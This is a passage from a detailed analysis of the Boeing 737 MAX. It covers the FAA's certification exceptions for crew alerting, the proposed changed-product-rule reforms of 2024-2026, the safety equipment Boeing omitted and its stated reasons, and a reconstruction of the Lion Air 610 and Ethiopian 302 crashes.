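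The number of pilots is another reason to doubt the estimate. The 75,000 were the people then using the old 737 alerts, and many of them would not have needed retraining until their airline bought the MAX, if it ever did. Boeing expected the MAX to make up less than half of the world's 737s until about 2030. If the estimate included the cost of retraining all of them at the outset, it overstated the cost of bringing the new version up to standard.

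Boeing also appears to have priced the rule as a package, although the FAA dropped only four clauses and could have weighed each one separately. The clause on suppressing false alerts was a good candidate for this, since Boeing later added a stick-shaker switch to the 737-10 without replacing the cockpit's alerting system. Such a switch was worth considering in 2014 and need not have cost anything near $10 billion. There may have been other partial solutions. In March 2022 Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing flight-control engineer, and Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA safety engineer, sent a Senate committee a proposal that they said would just meet the current rule without matching the system in Boeing's newer jets. AviationPros noted that it would still have required heavy investment from Boeing.

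This shows that the estimate needed careful checking, though not that full compliance would have been cheap. MITRE concluded that the estimate "was not something that could be effectively evaluated by the FAA". This is the most damaging of MITRE's findings, because the exception depended on weighing a cost against a benefit and the FAA could not verify the cost. When The Seattle Times asked about the decision in 2019, the FAA listed the factors it considers, including service experience and the action taken after earlier accidents, but did not mention cost.

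### The case for keeping 737 cockpits alike

Boeing also had an argument that did not depend on the $10 billion. About 6,400 737s were flying when it made its submission, and airlines would operate old and new versions side by side for what it called "two generations of 737 pilots". A pilot might fly an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon. If the same failure produced a light on one and a written message on the other, the pilot might look in the wrong place when time was short.

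The FAA took a similar view after the crashes. In 2020 it noted that the MAX's alerting system came from the 737 NG, which by then had flown more than 170 million hours, and that the redesigned MCAS kept the two aircraft's alerts and training in common. Boeing returned to the argument in 2022, when a law Congress had passed two years earlier could have required a modern alerting system on the MAX versions still awaiting approval. Aviation Week's *Boeing Says Data Does Not Support 737 Alerting Change* reported that Boeing considered adding such a system to the 737 too risky, even if the system itself was beneficial. Al Madar, who led Boeing's work on managing safety issues, warned of "unintended consequences" for pilots who moved between differently equipped 737s.

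Pilots who switch between versions with different alerting systems could confuse them, because people under stress fall back on habit. But The Air Current, an aviation news site, expected that a MAX with a different alerting system would need its own pilots, who probably would not move between the two. If airlines kept the two groups apart, most of this risk would disappear, and the remaining objection would be the expense of running two groups. Pilots would still have to change systems once, as they already do whenever they move to a different type of aircraft.

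The same argument can also be made for every new version. Boeing had considered EICAS for earlier versions of the 737 at least twice and decided against it. Each version that kept the old alerts added to the aircraft and pilots that the next version would have to match, which strengthened the case for leaving the cockpit unchanged. An exception that expired, or that Boeing had to justify again for each new version, would have allowed for the difficulty of changing over without making the old system permanent.

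### Are changed aircraft less safe in general?

Despite its verdict on the MAX, MITRE did not think that derivatives as a group were a bad idea. Congress had ordered the study in 2020 to assess two possible reforms. One was a time limit, after which any new version would need a complete new certification. The other was formal, public documentation of every exception.

MITRE recommended neither. It found no evidence that aircraft approved as derivatives had proved less safe than all-new ones, so a time limit would bring "no clear safety benefit", in the words of Aviation Week's *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*. It also estimated that certifying a derivative from scratch would add about $750 million to the cost. The Transportation Department's special committee had also concluded in January 2020 that derivatives are not inherently less safe than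 new designs, according to ATW's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*.

This is useful evidence against a blanket time limit, but it has weaknesses. Fatal airliner accidents are so rare, and all-new designs so few, that a moderate difference in safety might not show up in the records. Derivatives also start with an advantage, since years of service have already exposed many of the original design's faults. On average, that advantage can offset the drawbacks of older standards, but this doesn't make any particular exception a good one.

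Boeing claimed that one rule about alerts would cost $10 billion, more than thirteen times the $750 million extra cost of a full certification of the aircraft. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Boeing's included redesigning systems and retraining pilots.

MITRE's rejection of public documentation is less persuasive. It calculated that the FAA would need six more employees to do the work and "was unable to identify any safety benefit". But it had also found that the FAA could not evaluate Boeing's estimate. With public documentation, pilots' unions, airlines or rival engineers might have been able to evaluate it, or might at least have asked why it was so high. Six salaries would be a small cost for that.

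In *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, FAA engineer Mike Dostert proposed a 25-year limit on type certificates and a requirement that manufacturers seek an exemption for any design change that did not meet the latest standards. He argued that the changed product rule was meant to push manufacturers to meet current standards but had failed because of its exceptions. The exemption requirement would have opened Boeing's reasoning to comment in 2014, but it would also have applied to many small changes that nobody disputes.

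Dostert said that meeting the rules on cockpit design would have prevented the MAX accidents. MITRE made a less direct argument, that a new alerting system would have required simulator training, which would have removed Boeing's reason to limit what it disclosed about MCAS. The extra attention, MITRE argued, might have exposed MCAS's reliance on one vane. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them.

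MITRE proposed that the FAA identify a design's safety-critical features, including crew alerting, and negotiate with the manufacturer how to treat each one. Broderick, in *Mitre Urges More Safety Focus In Derivative Evaluations*, summarised the idea as keeping the existing process but doing more to isolate the rules that matter most for safety. The advantage is that effort would be concentrated where a mistake could kill people, but the outcome would still depend on bargaining, as it did in 2014. An FAA engineer quoted by AviationPros feared that managers at the FAA and Boeing would end up making critical decisions instead of front-line engineers.

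### The reforms of 2024 and 2026

Section 344(a)(1) of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 directs the FAA to propose a rule requiring it to give public notice and take comments before it finds compliance impractical. The FAA had set up the committee of manufacturers and trade associations a month before the law passed, to advise on the changed product rule more broadly. The committee delivered the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) in December of that year. In July 2025 the FAA asked it for more detail, including a definition of "impractical" and a process for public comment, and the committee answered in an addendum dated 8 July 2026.

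Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025. The committee was still working on the wording when that date passed.

Under the committee's proposed definition, complying with a newer standard may be impractical if it would "introduce technical risk and complexity not already present in the product" or take effort "beyond the scope of the intended design change". Either reason applies only if the gain in safety would not match the added risk, complexity or effort. The manufacturer must also justify why the aircraft is adequately safe without the newer standard.

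The last condition is an improvement, because it makes the manufacturer defend the design's safety, not just argue that changing it costs too much. The rest looks looser than the existing test. Current guidance allows an exception only when complying would increase spending substantially and improve safety very little. The new wording would allow one even for a larger safety gain, if that gain was not "commensurate" with the effort. It also measures the effort against the scope of the intended change, which the manufacturer sets. Boeing intended the MAX to be a 737 with new engines and a familiar cockpit, so a new alerting system would have fallen outside that scope. The wording on technical risk would also support Boeing's 2022 argument.

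The FAA committee proposed taking public comment on an exception after the manufacturer and the agency have agreed on it and on any additional conditions. The FAA would remove proprietary information, post the proposal on its web page for draft guidance, consider the comments, and then publish a memorandum recording its decision. The committee expects this to work as well as the process for special conditions, the custom rules that the FAA writes for novel features. But the FAA publishes those in the Federal Register, where a notice would reach more people.

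If this process had existed in 2014, outsiders could have seen which alerting clauses Boeing wanted to drop and how it accounted for the three earlier crashes. They might not have seen how it calculated the $10 billion figure, since a manufacturer would probably treat its cost breakdown as proprietary. A proposal would also be harder to reverse if the FAA had already agreed it with the manufacturer.

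The committee allowed the FAA to skip public comment if it found the proposed level of safety high enough that comments were unlikely to add anything, or if it had already taken comments on a similar proposal. Some allowance for routine cases makes sense, but the first waiver relies on the agency to predict what the public might tell it, and in 2014 the agency was confident enough in Boeing's analysis to accept it. Under the second, a manufacturer could go through public comment once and then use the same exception for later versions of the aircraft without further comment.

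The committee also wanted the commitment to appear in the new rule's preamble, which explains the regulation, rather than in the regulation itself. The FAA could probably change or set aside a commitment in the preamble more easily.

A wider gap is that public comment applies only to exceptions for impracticality. The 2024 law mentions no others, and the committee did not extend comment to cases where a newer standard would not contribute materially to safety. Much of Boeing's argument in 2014 was that better alerts would add very little. With some rewording, a manufacturer could make the same case under this second exception and avoid comment. A group of aviation authorities from several countries has proposed merging the two exceptions, which would close the gap if the comment requirement covered the merged version. The industry wants to keep them separate, and the committee left the matter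 open.

The international group and the committee also disagreed about when a change should count as significant. The authorities wanted an important new safety standard to be able to decide close cases, and gave the crew-alerting rule as an example. If a manufacturer changes how a cockpit's electronics work and interact with the pilots, the newer standard might show that the old assumptions no longer hold. The committee thought this would produce inconsistent decisions and discourage improvements, so it recommended judging significance by the change alone. In return, it proposed that a manufacturer could not use an older standard if that standard was "determined to be inadequate". This could become the strongest safeguard in the package, but its value depends on how readily the FAA would make that finding against a manufacturer.

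Of the committee's 23 voting members, 16 accepted the addendum as written, six (including Boeing) accepted it with a comment or an exception, and one did not vote. All 23 represent aerospace companies or their trade associations, so the vote shows that the industry finds the proposals acceptable, but it is little evidence of whether pilots or passengers would find them strict enough.

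## What equipment did Boeing leave off the 737 MAX, and what reasons did it give?

Boeing told the FAA that a modern alerting system for the 737 MAX would cost too much. It made no such formal case about the other equipment it left off. Investigators and reporters have pieced together its reasons from internal emails, executives' testimony and the recollections of engineers who were overruled. The evidence that cost was the deciding factor is much stronger for some items than for others.

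| Equipment | Reason Boeing recorded or gave | Evidence that cost decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern crew-alerting display | Too expensive for the safety it would add | Boeing's own submission to the FAA |
| Synthetic airspeed | It would put the plan for simulator-free training at risk | A 2013 email about training, and a 2019 complaint about cost and training |
| MCAS failure light | An existing light could do the job | Indirect: records about the cost of presenting MCAS as new |
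| Second sensor input to MCAS | Pilots could handle a false reading | No document |
| AOA DISAGREE alert on every aircraft | A software error, whose repair could wait because safety did not depend on the alert | No document |

### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

The FAA ranks the training pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft from Level A, which may only involve reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Level B training uses lectures or a computer course, followed by a test. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need Level B training at most to move to the MAX. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that this was a "design objective". In 2013 Boeing's target was 16 hours of training or less.

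In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably, for any reason. It also agreed to reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond 10 hours if the FAA required longer training or a simulator. According to Southwest's account to Congress, simulator training would have triggered the $1 million payment only if it stopped pilots from flying both versions, though the payment is often remembered as being for simulator training itself. Southwest planned to have nearly 400 MAXs by 2026, so paying for all of them would have cost Boeing about $400 million.

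Other airlines would have faced a shortage of simulators. In January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots. Training them all in pairs, in two-hour sessions, for 20 hours a day would have taken seven months and left no time for any other use of the simulator. Airlines that scheduled the same pilots on both the MAX and older 737s could not have used the MAX freely until that training was finished.

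In July 2014, long before the FAA had decided what training to require, Boeing said in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. In February 2015 the 737's chief technical pilot, who dealt with the FAA on training, told the program's leaders that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for early customers. Internal Boeing emails show that in April 2015 he objected to building interactive desktop trainers for pilots new to the 737, because the FAA might then require NG pilots to use them too. He wrote that Boeing had a contractual obligation to keep the difference course to two days of Level B training.

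The FAA provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016, and Boeing expected the course to take less than four hours. A Boeing employee who worked on marketing said training was central to the company's financial analyses.

Boeing's aim of keeping pilot training short gave it a reason to resist any equipment that changed what pilots had to know, even if the equipment was cheap. A short course is not unsafe in itself, and the FAA made the final decision.

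### Synthetic airspeed

Synthetic airspeed is an estimate of speed that does not come from the pitot probes. In steady, level flight, the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight, and lift depends on speed and angle of attack, so a computer can calculate the speed from the weight and the angle of attack. Boeing already used such a system on the 787, with an algorithm that also accounts for the position of the control surfaces.

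Comparing the estimate with the pitot reading can expose a bad vane. Lift rises with the square of speed, so if a false angle makes the wing seem four times as effective as it is, the estimated speed comes out at half the true one. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 250 knots and the left vane has failed in this way. The two pitot readings and the estimate from the right vane would all be close to 250 knots, while the estimate from the left vane would be 125. The computer could then reject the left vane. (In practice a bad vane also distorts the measured airspeed on its own side, but by much less.)

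Gates, Miletich and Kamb (2019), in the Seattle Times investigation *Boeing whistleblower*, traced the proposal for synthetic airspeed on the MAX to Carlo Ruelos, a veteran Boeing engineer. Ruelos saw that the MAX's new air-data computer, which had more processing power than the NG's, could run a variant of the 787's system. A group that studied accidents in which pilots had lost control took up the idea. Its members included Curtis Ewbank and Rick Ludtke, who both worked on cockpit design. The group wrote a memo seeking six improvements across Boeing's aircraft, and the vice president in charge of the company's engineering design centers signed it. The memo recommended adding synthetic airspeed to the MAX with the next suitable software update.

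A technical pilot had already put the objection on training in writing on 26 February 2013. He had just heard about synthetic airspeed on a conference call, and he warned colleagues that it would drastically alter the checklist for unreliable airspeed, part of which pilots must know by heart. He wrote that making it standard would "likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training". His warning is the clearest surviving link between the training aim and a particular piece of safety equipment, but it is one employee's forecast, not a record of a decision.

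Ewbank described the decision in an internal ethics complaint filed seven weeks after the second crash. He wrote that his group had presented its proposals around 2014, that managers twice rejected synthetic airspeed because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", and that Teal then turned it down for the same reasons. Boeing declined to discuss the complaint, and the newspaper could not reach Teal.

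Ewbank was recalling events about five years old, and he had left Boeing for a time because he was unhappy with its priorities. The 2013 email, which predates both the crashes and the dispute, supports what he said about training. What he said about cost has weaker support. Ludtke inferred that Boeing rejected the system "probably because of cost", though he also recalled a rule that nothing would go on the MAX unless function or certification required it. An anonymous former test pilot told the newspaper that the wish to avoid simulator training had blocked possible updates to the cockpit electronics.

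Ray Craig, the MAX's former chief pilot, gave a different account. He respected Ewbank, but did not think the system was ready to install and said it was not "a simple plug-and-play". He could not recall why Boeing had turned it down. In the 2013 emails, another employee also called synthetic airspeed "a challenge" on the 737, which lacked something that the 787 had, so Boeing would need a different design.

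The published email does not identify the missing item, but one possibility is that the 737 had too few sensors. In the example above, two vanes and two pitot systems are enough to isolate one bad vane. If ice froze both vanes at the same angle, however, the two airspeed estimates based on them would agree, as would the two pitot readings, and the computer could not tell which pair to trust. A shortage of sensors is therefore a better argument against relying on synthetic airspeed in every situation than against using it to catch a single faulty vane. Neither Ewbank nor Craig gave it as the reason for the refusal.

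### The modern alerting display

Boeing documented its cost argument against EICAS with a $10 billion estimate. It was also weighing the display's effect on pilot training while it prepared a case about cost and safety. In an email to senior engineers on 4 May 2013, Teal listed 14 open risks and design studies, one of which was keeping pilot training within 16 hours of Level B. He named the study of how to comply with the crew-alerting rule as one of the threats to that goal.

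The training aim also affected alerts that Boeing did fit. The MAX gained messages to warn pilots when the autopilot was nearing the limit of its control over the aircraft's roll. In July 2014 a colleague told the chief technical pilot that the checklists should tell pilots to correct the aircraft with rudder or aileron, because many would need the instruction. He replied that the checklist would only state the condition, since this was "the path with the least risk to Level B". When his colleague worried that younger pilots no longer found the skill intuitive, he agreed that this was probably true, and called the training requirement "a bad excuse" but one he was under pressure to accept.

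In November 2014 a human factors specialist wrote two sets of questions for pilots in a test of these alerts. One set, marked for Boeing only, asked pilots who had flown without the alerts what warnings they would have wanted. The specialist explained that the answers might differ from Boeing's design and that Boeing did not want to suggest such a conflict to the FAA. The FAA would therefore not have seen the answers, although what pilots expect before they are briefed is useful evidence of how they will react to a surprise. Boeing had some excuse, because the answers would have been guesses by pilots who had not been briefed, and it had already tried out its design in demonstrations.

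Ewbank made a broader accusation in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from interviews with seven engineers and officials. He alleged that Boeing had "creatively hidden or outright withheld" flaws in the MAX's older alerting system from the FAA. The 2014 email shows that at least one employee was willing to keep unwelcome answers about alerts from the agency, but it concerns different alerts and is far from enough to prove his claim.

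### The MCAS light

A Boeing design memo of 8 November 2012 included a mock-up of a light on the flight control panel that would come on if MCAS failed to work when needed. It was not designed to warn that MCAS was working when it should not be.

John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told the House Committee in October 2019 that the company had dropped the light because it had built its function into an existing one, labelled SPEED TRIM FAIL. The speed trim system, already on the 737 NG, moves the stabilizer to help keep the aircraft's speed stable, and Boeing treated MCAS as an extension of it.

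Notes from a May 2014 meeting show that employees were still discussing how to tell pilots about an MCAS failure. The failure would be classed as minor if a light showed it and as major otherwise, and a major failure carries a stricter limit. The notes also record questions about what the crew would do with the information and whether the speed trim light could be used. According to the notes, the speed trim system "is not all that reliable", which suggests that pilots would learn little about MCAS from a shared light if it often came on for another reason.

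None of this mentions money, but cost was a motive in Boeing's decision to present MCAS as part of speed trim. An entry in Boeing's issue-tracking database from May 2013 begins, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". It lists changes to manuals, training and maintenance documents, and suggests replacing the name MCAS with "revised speed trim". According to a follow-up email in June, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The team decided to use the name inside Boeing and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, and an employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed.

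Boeing disputes that it hid MCAS. It told the House Committee that the team had decided to keep the name, and that employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA and to customers by name and as new. A July 2014 presentation to Southwest did explain it on two slides. But Boeing's reply left out the team's decision about how to describe MCAS externally. In March 2016 the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying that it operated far outside normal flight, and the FAA agreed. He sent the request a few hours after program leaders had approved the more powerful version. The House Committee could not establish whether he knew about that change.

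Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later said the company wanted manuals to contain only what pilots would find useful. That may have been part of the motive, but the 2013 records show that cost was too. The records relate to the light only indirectly, in that a separate MCAS light would have been hard to reconcile with the claim that MCAS was merely speed trim.

### A second sensor input to MCAS

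Letting MCAS compare the MAX's two vanes would have required new software and testing but no extra sensor. Boeing had also built a more cautious version of MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which it derived from its 767. That version uses at least two vanes and moves the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots can switch it off by pulling back on the control column.

The first version of MCAS on the MAX had a partial check against a faulty angle-of-attack vane. According to Gates and colleagues, it required both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, the extra load that people feel in a hard turn. A different sensor measures G-force, so a bad vane alone could not trigger MCAS in level flight. Boeing dropped the G-force condition in March 2016, when it extended MCAS to low speeds. An aircraft can approach a stall slowly without unusual G-force, so the condition would have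 kept MCAS from working in the situation that had worried Boeing's test pilots. This handling concern explains why Boeing removed the G-force check, but not why it left out the second vane.

In December 2015, three months before that change, a Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA asked in an email whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS "or is there some checking that occurs?" Boeing's recorded answer was its decision against a redesign at a June 2016 review meeting. Boeing later told the House Committee that the engineers and pilots in those discussions believed crews could manage the problem with well-understood techniques.

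The House Committee's chapter on MCAS draws on emails, test records, meeting notes and interviews, but cites no document in which anyone at Boeing estimated the cost of a second input or refused one because of cost. Elsewhere the committee argues that Boeing's faulty assumptions about training led to the lack of redundancy in MCAS. It cites the December 2015 email for this, but the passage it quotes mentions neither cost nor training. Teal told the committee that he did not know MCAS depended on one vane when he approved it, so by his account he could not have weighed the cost of a second.

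If MCAS had compared two vanes, it would have had to shut down when they disagreed. Boeing might then have had to tell pilots about the shutdown, which could have required a new alert, a new checklist and more training. The redesigned aircraft does alert pilots when the vanes disagree. But Boeing already planned to use the speed trim light to signal an MCAS failure, and could perhaps have used it for this shutdown too, with little or no extra training.

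The better-documented explanation is that Boeing's safety assessment put a false activation in a category that did not require a second input. Engineers who believed the assessment had no need to argue about cost. Money may have influenced how hard anyone questioned the assessment, since the 2013 team had wanted to avoid putting a new system in the pilots' manual, but this is an inference.

### The AOA DISAGREE alert

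Boeing intended every MAX to have the AOA DISAGREE alert, which it had made standard on the 737 NG in 2006 after a customer asked for it. The angle-of-attack indicator, a small dial on the pilots' main screen that shows the angle, was a separate option. Fewer than 20 percent of the MAXs delivered before the first crash had one.

A series of software changes made the standard alert depend on the optional dial. Boeing's supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, wrote the display software to Boeing's specification. In January 2014 a joint review produced a requirement to link the alert to the dial. In June Collins noticed that the higher-level requirements did not specify whether they should be linked and asked Boeing to clarify. In November Boeing said the alert should not depend on the dial, and Collins delivered versions that worked that way.

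Boeing then found another fault, in which the alert could appear at the same time as a flag showing that one side had no valid angle-of-attack data. The computer was comparing a good reading with a meaningless one. In July 2015 Collins fixed this by making the software check that the dial was on the screen before showing the alert. On aircraft without the dial, the check always failed, so the alert never appeared. Boeing tested the change, confirmed that it fixed the flag problem, and accepted it without noticing the side effect.

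Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines had begun flying the MAX. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, and a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed that the repair could wait. Boeing scheduled the repair for 2020, as part of the software for the 737-10, which it then expected to enter service that year.

Employees also discussed telling the airlines. One wrote on 5 October 2017 that pilots needed a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a less urgent notice, because he did not consider the matter a safety issue and pilots had no procedure that depended on the alert. Boeing prepared the notice but never sent it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that still described a working alert. By the time of the Lion Air crash two months later, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft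 on which the alert did not work. When asked in 2019, Hamilton said he was not sure why Boeing had not told its customers.

Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after that crash. In December 2018, a Boeing safety board decided that the fault was not a safety issue, and an FAA board also found no unsafe condition. But Boeing acknowledged to the House Committee that the alert would help crews understand the effects of an undetected vane failure.

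In July 2019 Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, wrote that the safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design it had to work on every MAX. This weakens Boeing's defense, because the company had used a judgment about safety to justify delivering aircraft that did not match their approved design. Muilenburg told Congress that the company had made a mistake.

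Only airlines that bought the dial had a working alert, so in practice Boeing sold the alert as an extra, as people often said after the crashes. Boeing's 2014 instructions to Collins show that it had not planned this. Boeing says on its public page that it "doesn't put a price on required safety features". Selling the dial as an option is consistent with that statement, because no rule required one, but the statement doesn't cover useful equipment that the rules leave to the manufacturer.

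Cost may have mattered more in the delay. Waiting for the 737-10 software spared Boeing a separate round of changes, testing and approval, although no document in the House Committee's account gives that as the reason. Once Boeing gave the repair priority, it took a little over three months. Boeing sent Collins revised requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA approved the new software on 25 February 2019.

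## Would the missing equipment have prevented the two 737 MAX crashes?

Letting MCAS compare the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes would almost certainly have prevented the Lion Air crash, and probably the Ethiopian one. The other items would only have given the pilots information or options, so their value depends on what the two pilots could have noticed, worked out and done within a few minutes.

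The flight recorders survived both crashes, so investigators could time the alarms and trim commands to the second. They could also compare the crashes with the Lion Air aircraft's flight from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before it crashed, when it had the same fault but landed safely.

### How the Lion Air aircraft got a bad vane

On 26 October 2018 the speed and altitude readings on the captain's side of the Lion Air aircraft began to drop out. Over the next two days engineers ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and erased fault messages, but the problem kept coming back. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, which had a faulty wire that lost contact below about 60°C. The replacement was a used unit that a Florida workshop had repaired a year earlier, and it read about 21 degrees too high. Investigators later showed that a switch on one of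 the workshop's instruments, if left in the wrong position, could shift both of the sensor's outputs by the same amount without the workshop's tests detecting it.

Boeing's manual required engineers to check the sensor after installing it. Denpasar did not have the recommended tool, so the engineer used the approved alternative of turning the vane by hand to three positions and reading the angle at each from a computer display. The engineer did not write the angles down. He or she later gave investigators photographs, but one showed a time before the new sensor had arrived and others came from a different aircraft. When US investigators and Boeing tried the same check on a sensor with a 33-degree error, the display showed minus 31.9 degrees, when the manual allowed no more than 5 degrees either way. The existing check, done properly, would have kept the aircraft from flying with the faulty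 sensor.

### The three flights

On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the left stick shaker ran from takeoff until the end of the flight. The crew saw messages that the two sides disagreed about airspeed and altitude, and a warning light for a pressure fault in the system that gives the control column its feel. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots trimmed it back up. At about 10,000 feet they used the cutout switches, which stopped the nose-down trim. The captain later turned the switches back on, but the problem returned almost at once, according to the Polish aviation publisher Altair. The captain cut off the trim motor again, and the crew trimmed by hand to Jakarta. They had worked through three checklists, none of which included an instruction to land at the nearest airport.

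Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with the same vane. The stick shaker started at 06:20:35 as the nose lifted, and within ten seconds the first officer called out that the airspeeds disagreed. The flaps came fully up at 06:22:33, and an automatic command moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds (units are degrees on the cockpit scale, where zero is fully nose-down). The captain trimmed the nose back up and called for flaps again. Extending them kept MCAS from acting.

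At 06:25:27 the flaps were up again, and the cockpit recorder had picked up no discussion of retracting them. Over the next five minutes MCAS commanded nose-down trim 21 times, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. Meanwhile the first officer read the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him more than a minute to find.

At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. In the last minute MCAS ran for a total of about 24 seconds, and the first officer trimmed against it for about ten. With the flaps up, the thumb switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, so he needed to press them for longer than MCAS had run to cancel its movement. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the recording ended at 06:31:54.

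On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the left angle-of-attack vane failed in the air. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB), records that the vane's reading began to climb at 08:38:44, just after liftoff. Within a second it reached 74.5 degrees, while the right vane showed about 15. The left stick shaker started, and four seconds later a light came on for a fault in the anti-icing system. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. On the third attempt it stayed on for 32 seconds, but the false angle had made the calculated minimum speed too high, so the autopilot lowered the nose to go faster. When it disengaged, the aircraft was descending and had never been more than about 1,400 feet above the airport.

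MCAS first activated at 08:40:00 and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain trimmed nose up for two seconds, MCAS activated again, and he trimmed nose up for nine more seconds. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The crew moved the switches at about 08:40:38, when the stabilizer was at 2.3 units.

The next MCAS command therefore had no effect, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. Both pilots pulled on the column, at times with more than 100 pounds of force. SKYbrary notes that the engines were still at their takeoff setting. The aircraft exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots. The first officer tried the trim wheel and, at 08:41:56, said it was not working. By 08:43:11 the crew had turned the switches back on and made two short nose-up inputs. Ten seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer to 1 unit,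 and the aircraft dived into the ground.

| | Denpasar to Jakarta, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the vanes | About 21° | About 21° | 59°, later about 49° |
| Liftoff to first large nose-down command | Not long after the flaps came up | 1 min 53 s | About 1 min 15 s |
| MCAS commands | Repeated | At least 26 after the flaps last came up | 4, one of them without effect |
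| Cutout switches | Used twice, then left off | Never used | Used 38 s after the first command, later turned back on |
| Outcome | Landed | 189 killed | 157 killed |

### A comparison of the two vanes

Boeing's revised software shuts MCAS off when the two vanes' readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The gap was about four times that size on the two Lion Air flights and at least eight times on the Ethiopian one, and on all three flights it appeared before the flaps came up. Comparing the readings would therefore have disabled MCAS before it could act, without the pilots having to recognise a fault.

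The crews would still have had the stick shaker and the conflicting instruments. Flight 610 provides evidence that its crew could have coped with these. For more than two minutes, while the flaps were out and MCAS was inactive, the captain kept control and climbed to about 5,000 feet, though all the alarms continued. In December 2018, investigators from Indonesia and the United States, with Boeing and Lion Air, flew the same situation in Boeing's engineering simulator. They kept the flaps at the takeoff setting, worked through the checklists and returned to land without significant trouble. They knew what was coming, so their success is weaker evidence than the captain's during the actual flight.

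The Ethiopian case is less certain. The captain had kept the aircraft in trim with the thumb switches until he engaged the autopilot, and without MCAS he could have continued to do so. But the false reading also made the autopilot lower the nose, and a sensor comparison built only into MCAS would not have prevented that. The crew would still have had to recover from a shallow descent close to the ground, which most crews could do with plenty of engine power and controls that worked normally.

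Boeing said after the Indonesian investigation that its changes to MCAS would prevent the flight control conditions of that accident "from ever happening again". The claim is well founded for MCAS itself, since the changes also limit the system to one command when the vane is wrong. It does not cover the other effects of a bad vane, such as a false stall warning or wrong data reaching the autopilot.

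### Stopping MCAS without losing electric trim

The MAX's two cutout switches looked like those of the 737 NG but worked differently. On the NG, one switch cut off the pilots' thumb switches and the other cut off the automatic commands, while on the MAX either switch cut off both. MCAS sent its commands through the autopilot's trim circuit, so with the NG arrangement a crew could have shut off MCAS and still used the thumb switches.

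This would have mattered most on the Ethiopian flight. The crew identified the right switches in 38 seconds, amid a stall warning and ground-proximity alerts, but then had no practical way to undo the movement MCAS had already made. Turning the wheel by hand works against the force of the air on the tail, which grows with the square of speed, and pulling on the column adds to the load. The aircraft sped up from 332 to about 367 knots while the switches were off, which by itself would have raised that force by about a fifth.

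The Ethiopian crew could have corrected the stabilizer quickly with electric trim. On Flight 610, eight seconds on the thumb switches moved the stabilizer about 1.6 units. At that rate, the Ethiopian captain would have needed about 12 seconds to move it from 2.3 units back to 4.6, its position before MCAS acted, and he had two and a half minutes.

The 737 NG's older cutout switches would have helped only with a different checklist, or with pilots who knew what each switch did. The NG's checklist for a runaway stabilizer told pilots to move both switches, so a crew that followed it would have lost electric trim on that aircraft too. Even without the older switches, the captain could have trimmed all the way back before using the cutout switches, because the thumb switches override MCAS while a pilot is pressing them. He stopped trimming too early, perhaps because the ground-proximity alerts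 had just ended.

A separate MCAS switch would not have helped Flight 610, whose crew never used the cutout switches they had. The crew on the flight the evening before didn't need one either. They used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand for the rest of the trip, which suggests that the MAX's switches were adequate if a crew used them before the stabilizer had moved too far or the speed had risen too high.

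### An alert, a dial and a way to silence the stick shaker

The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work on either aircraft, because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display. If it had worked, it would have appeared about ten seconds after liftoff on both flights. The Lion Air crew would have had about 100 seconds before the first large nose-down command, and the Ethiopian crew about 65.

The Lion Air crew could not have identified MCAS from the alert, because their manuals did not describe the system. At most, the alert might have helped them stop looking for other causes. The first officer sought an independent check by asking the controller for the aircraft's altitude on radar, but that figure came from the aircraft's own transponder and was no more reliable than the one on his instruments.

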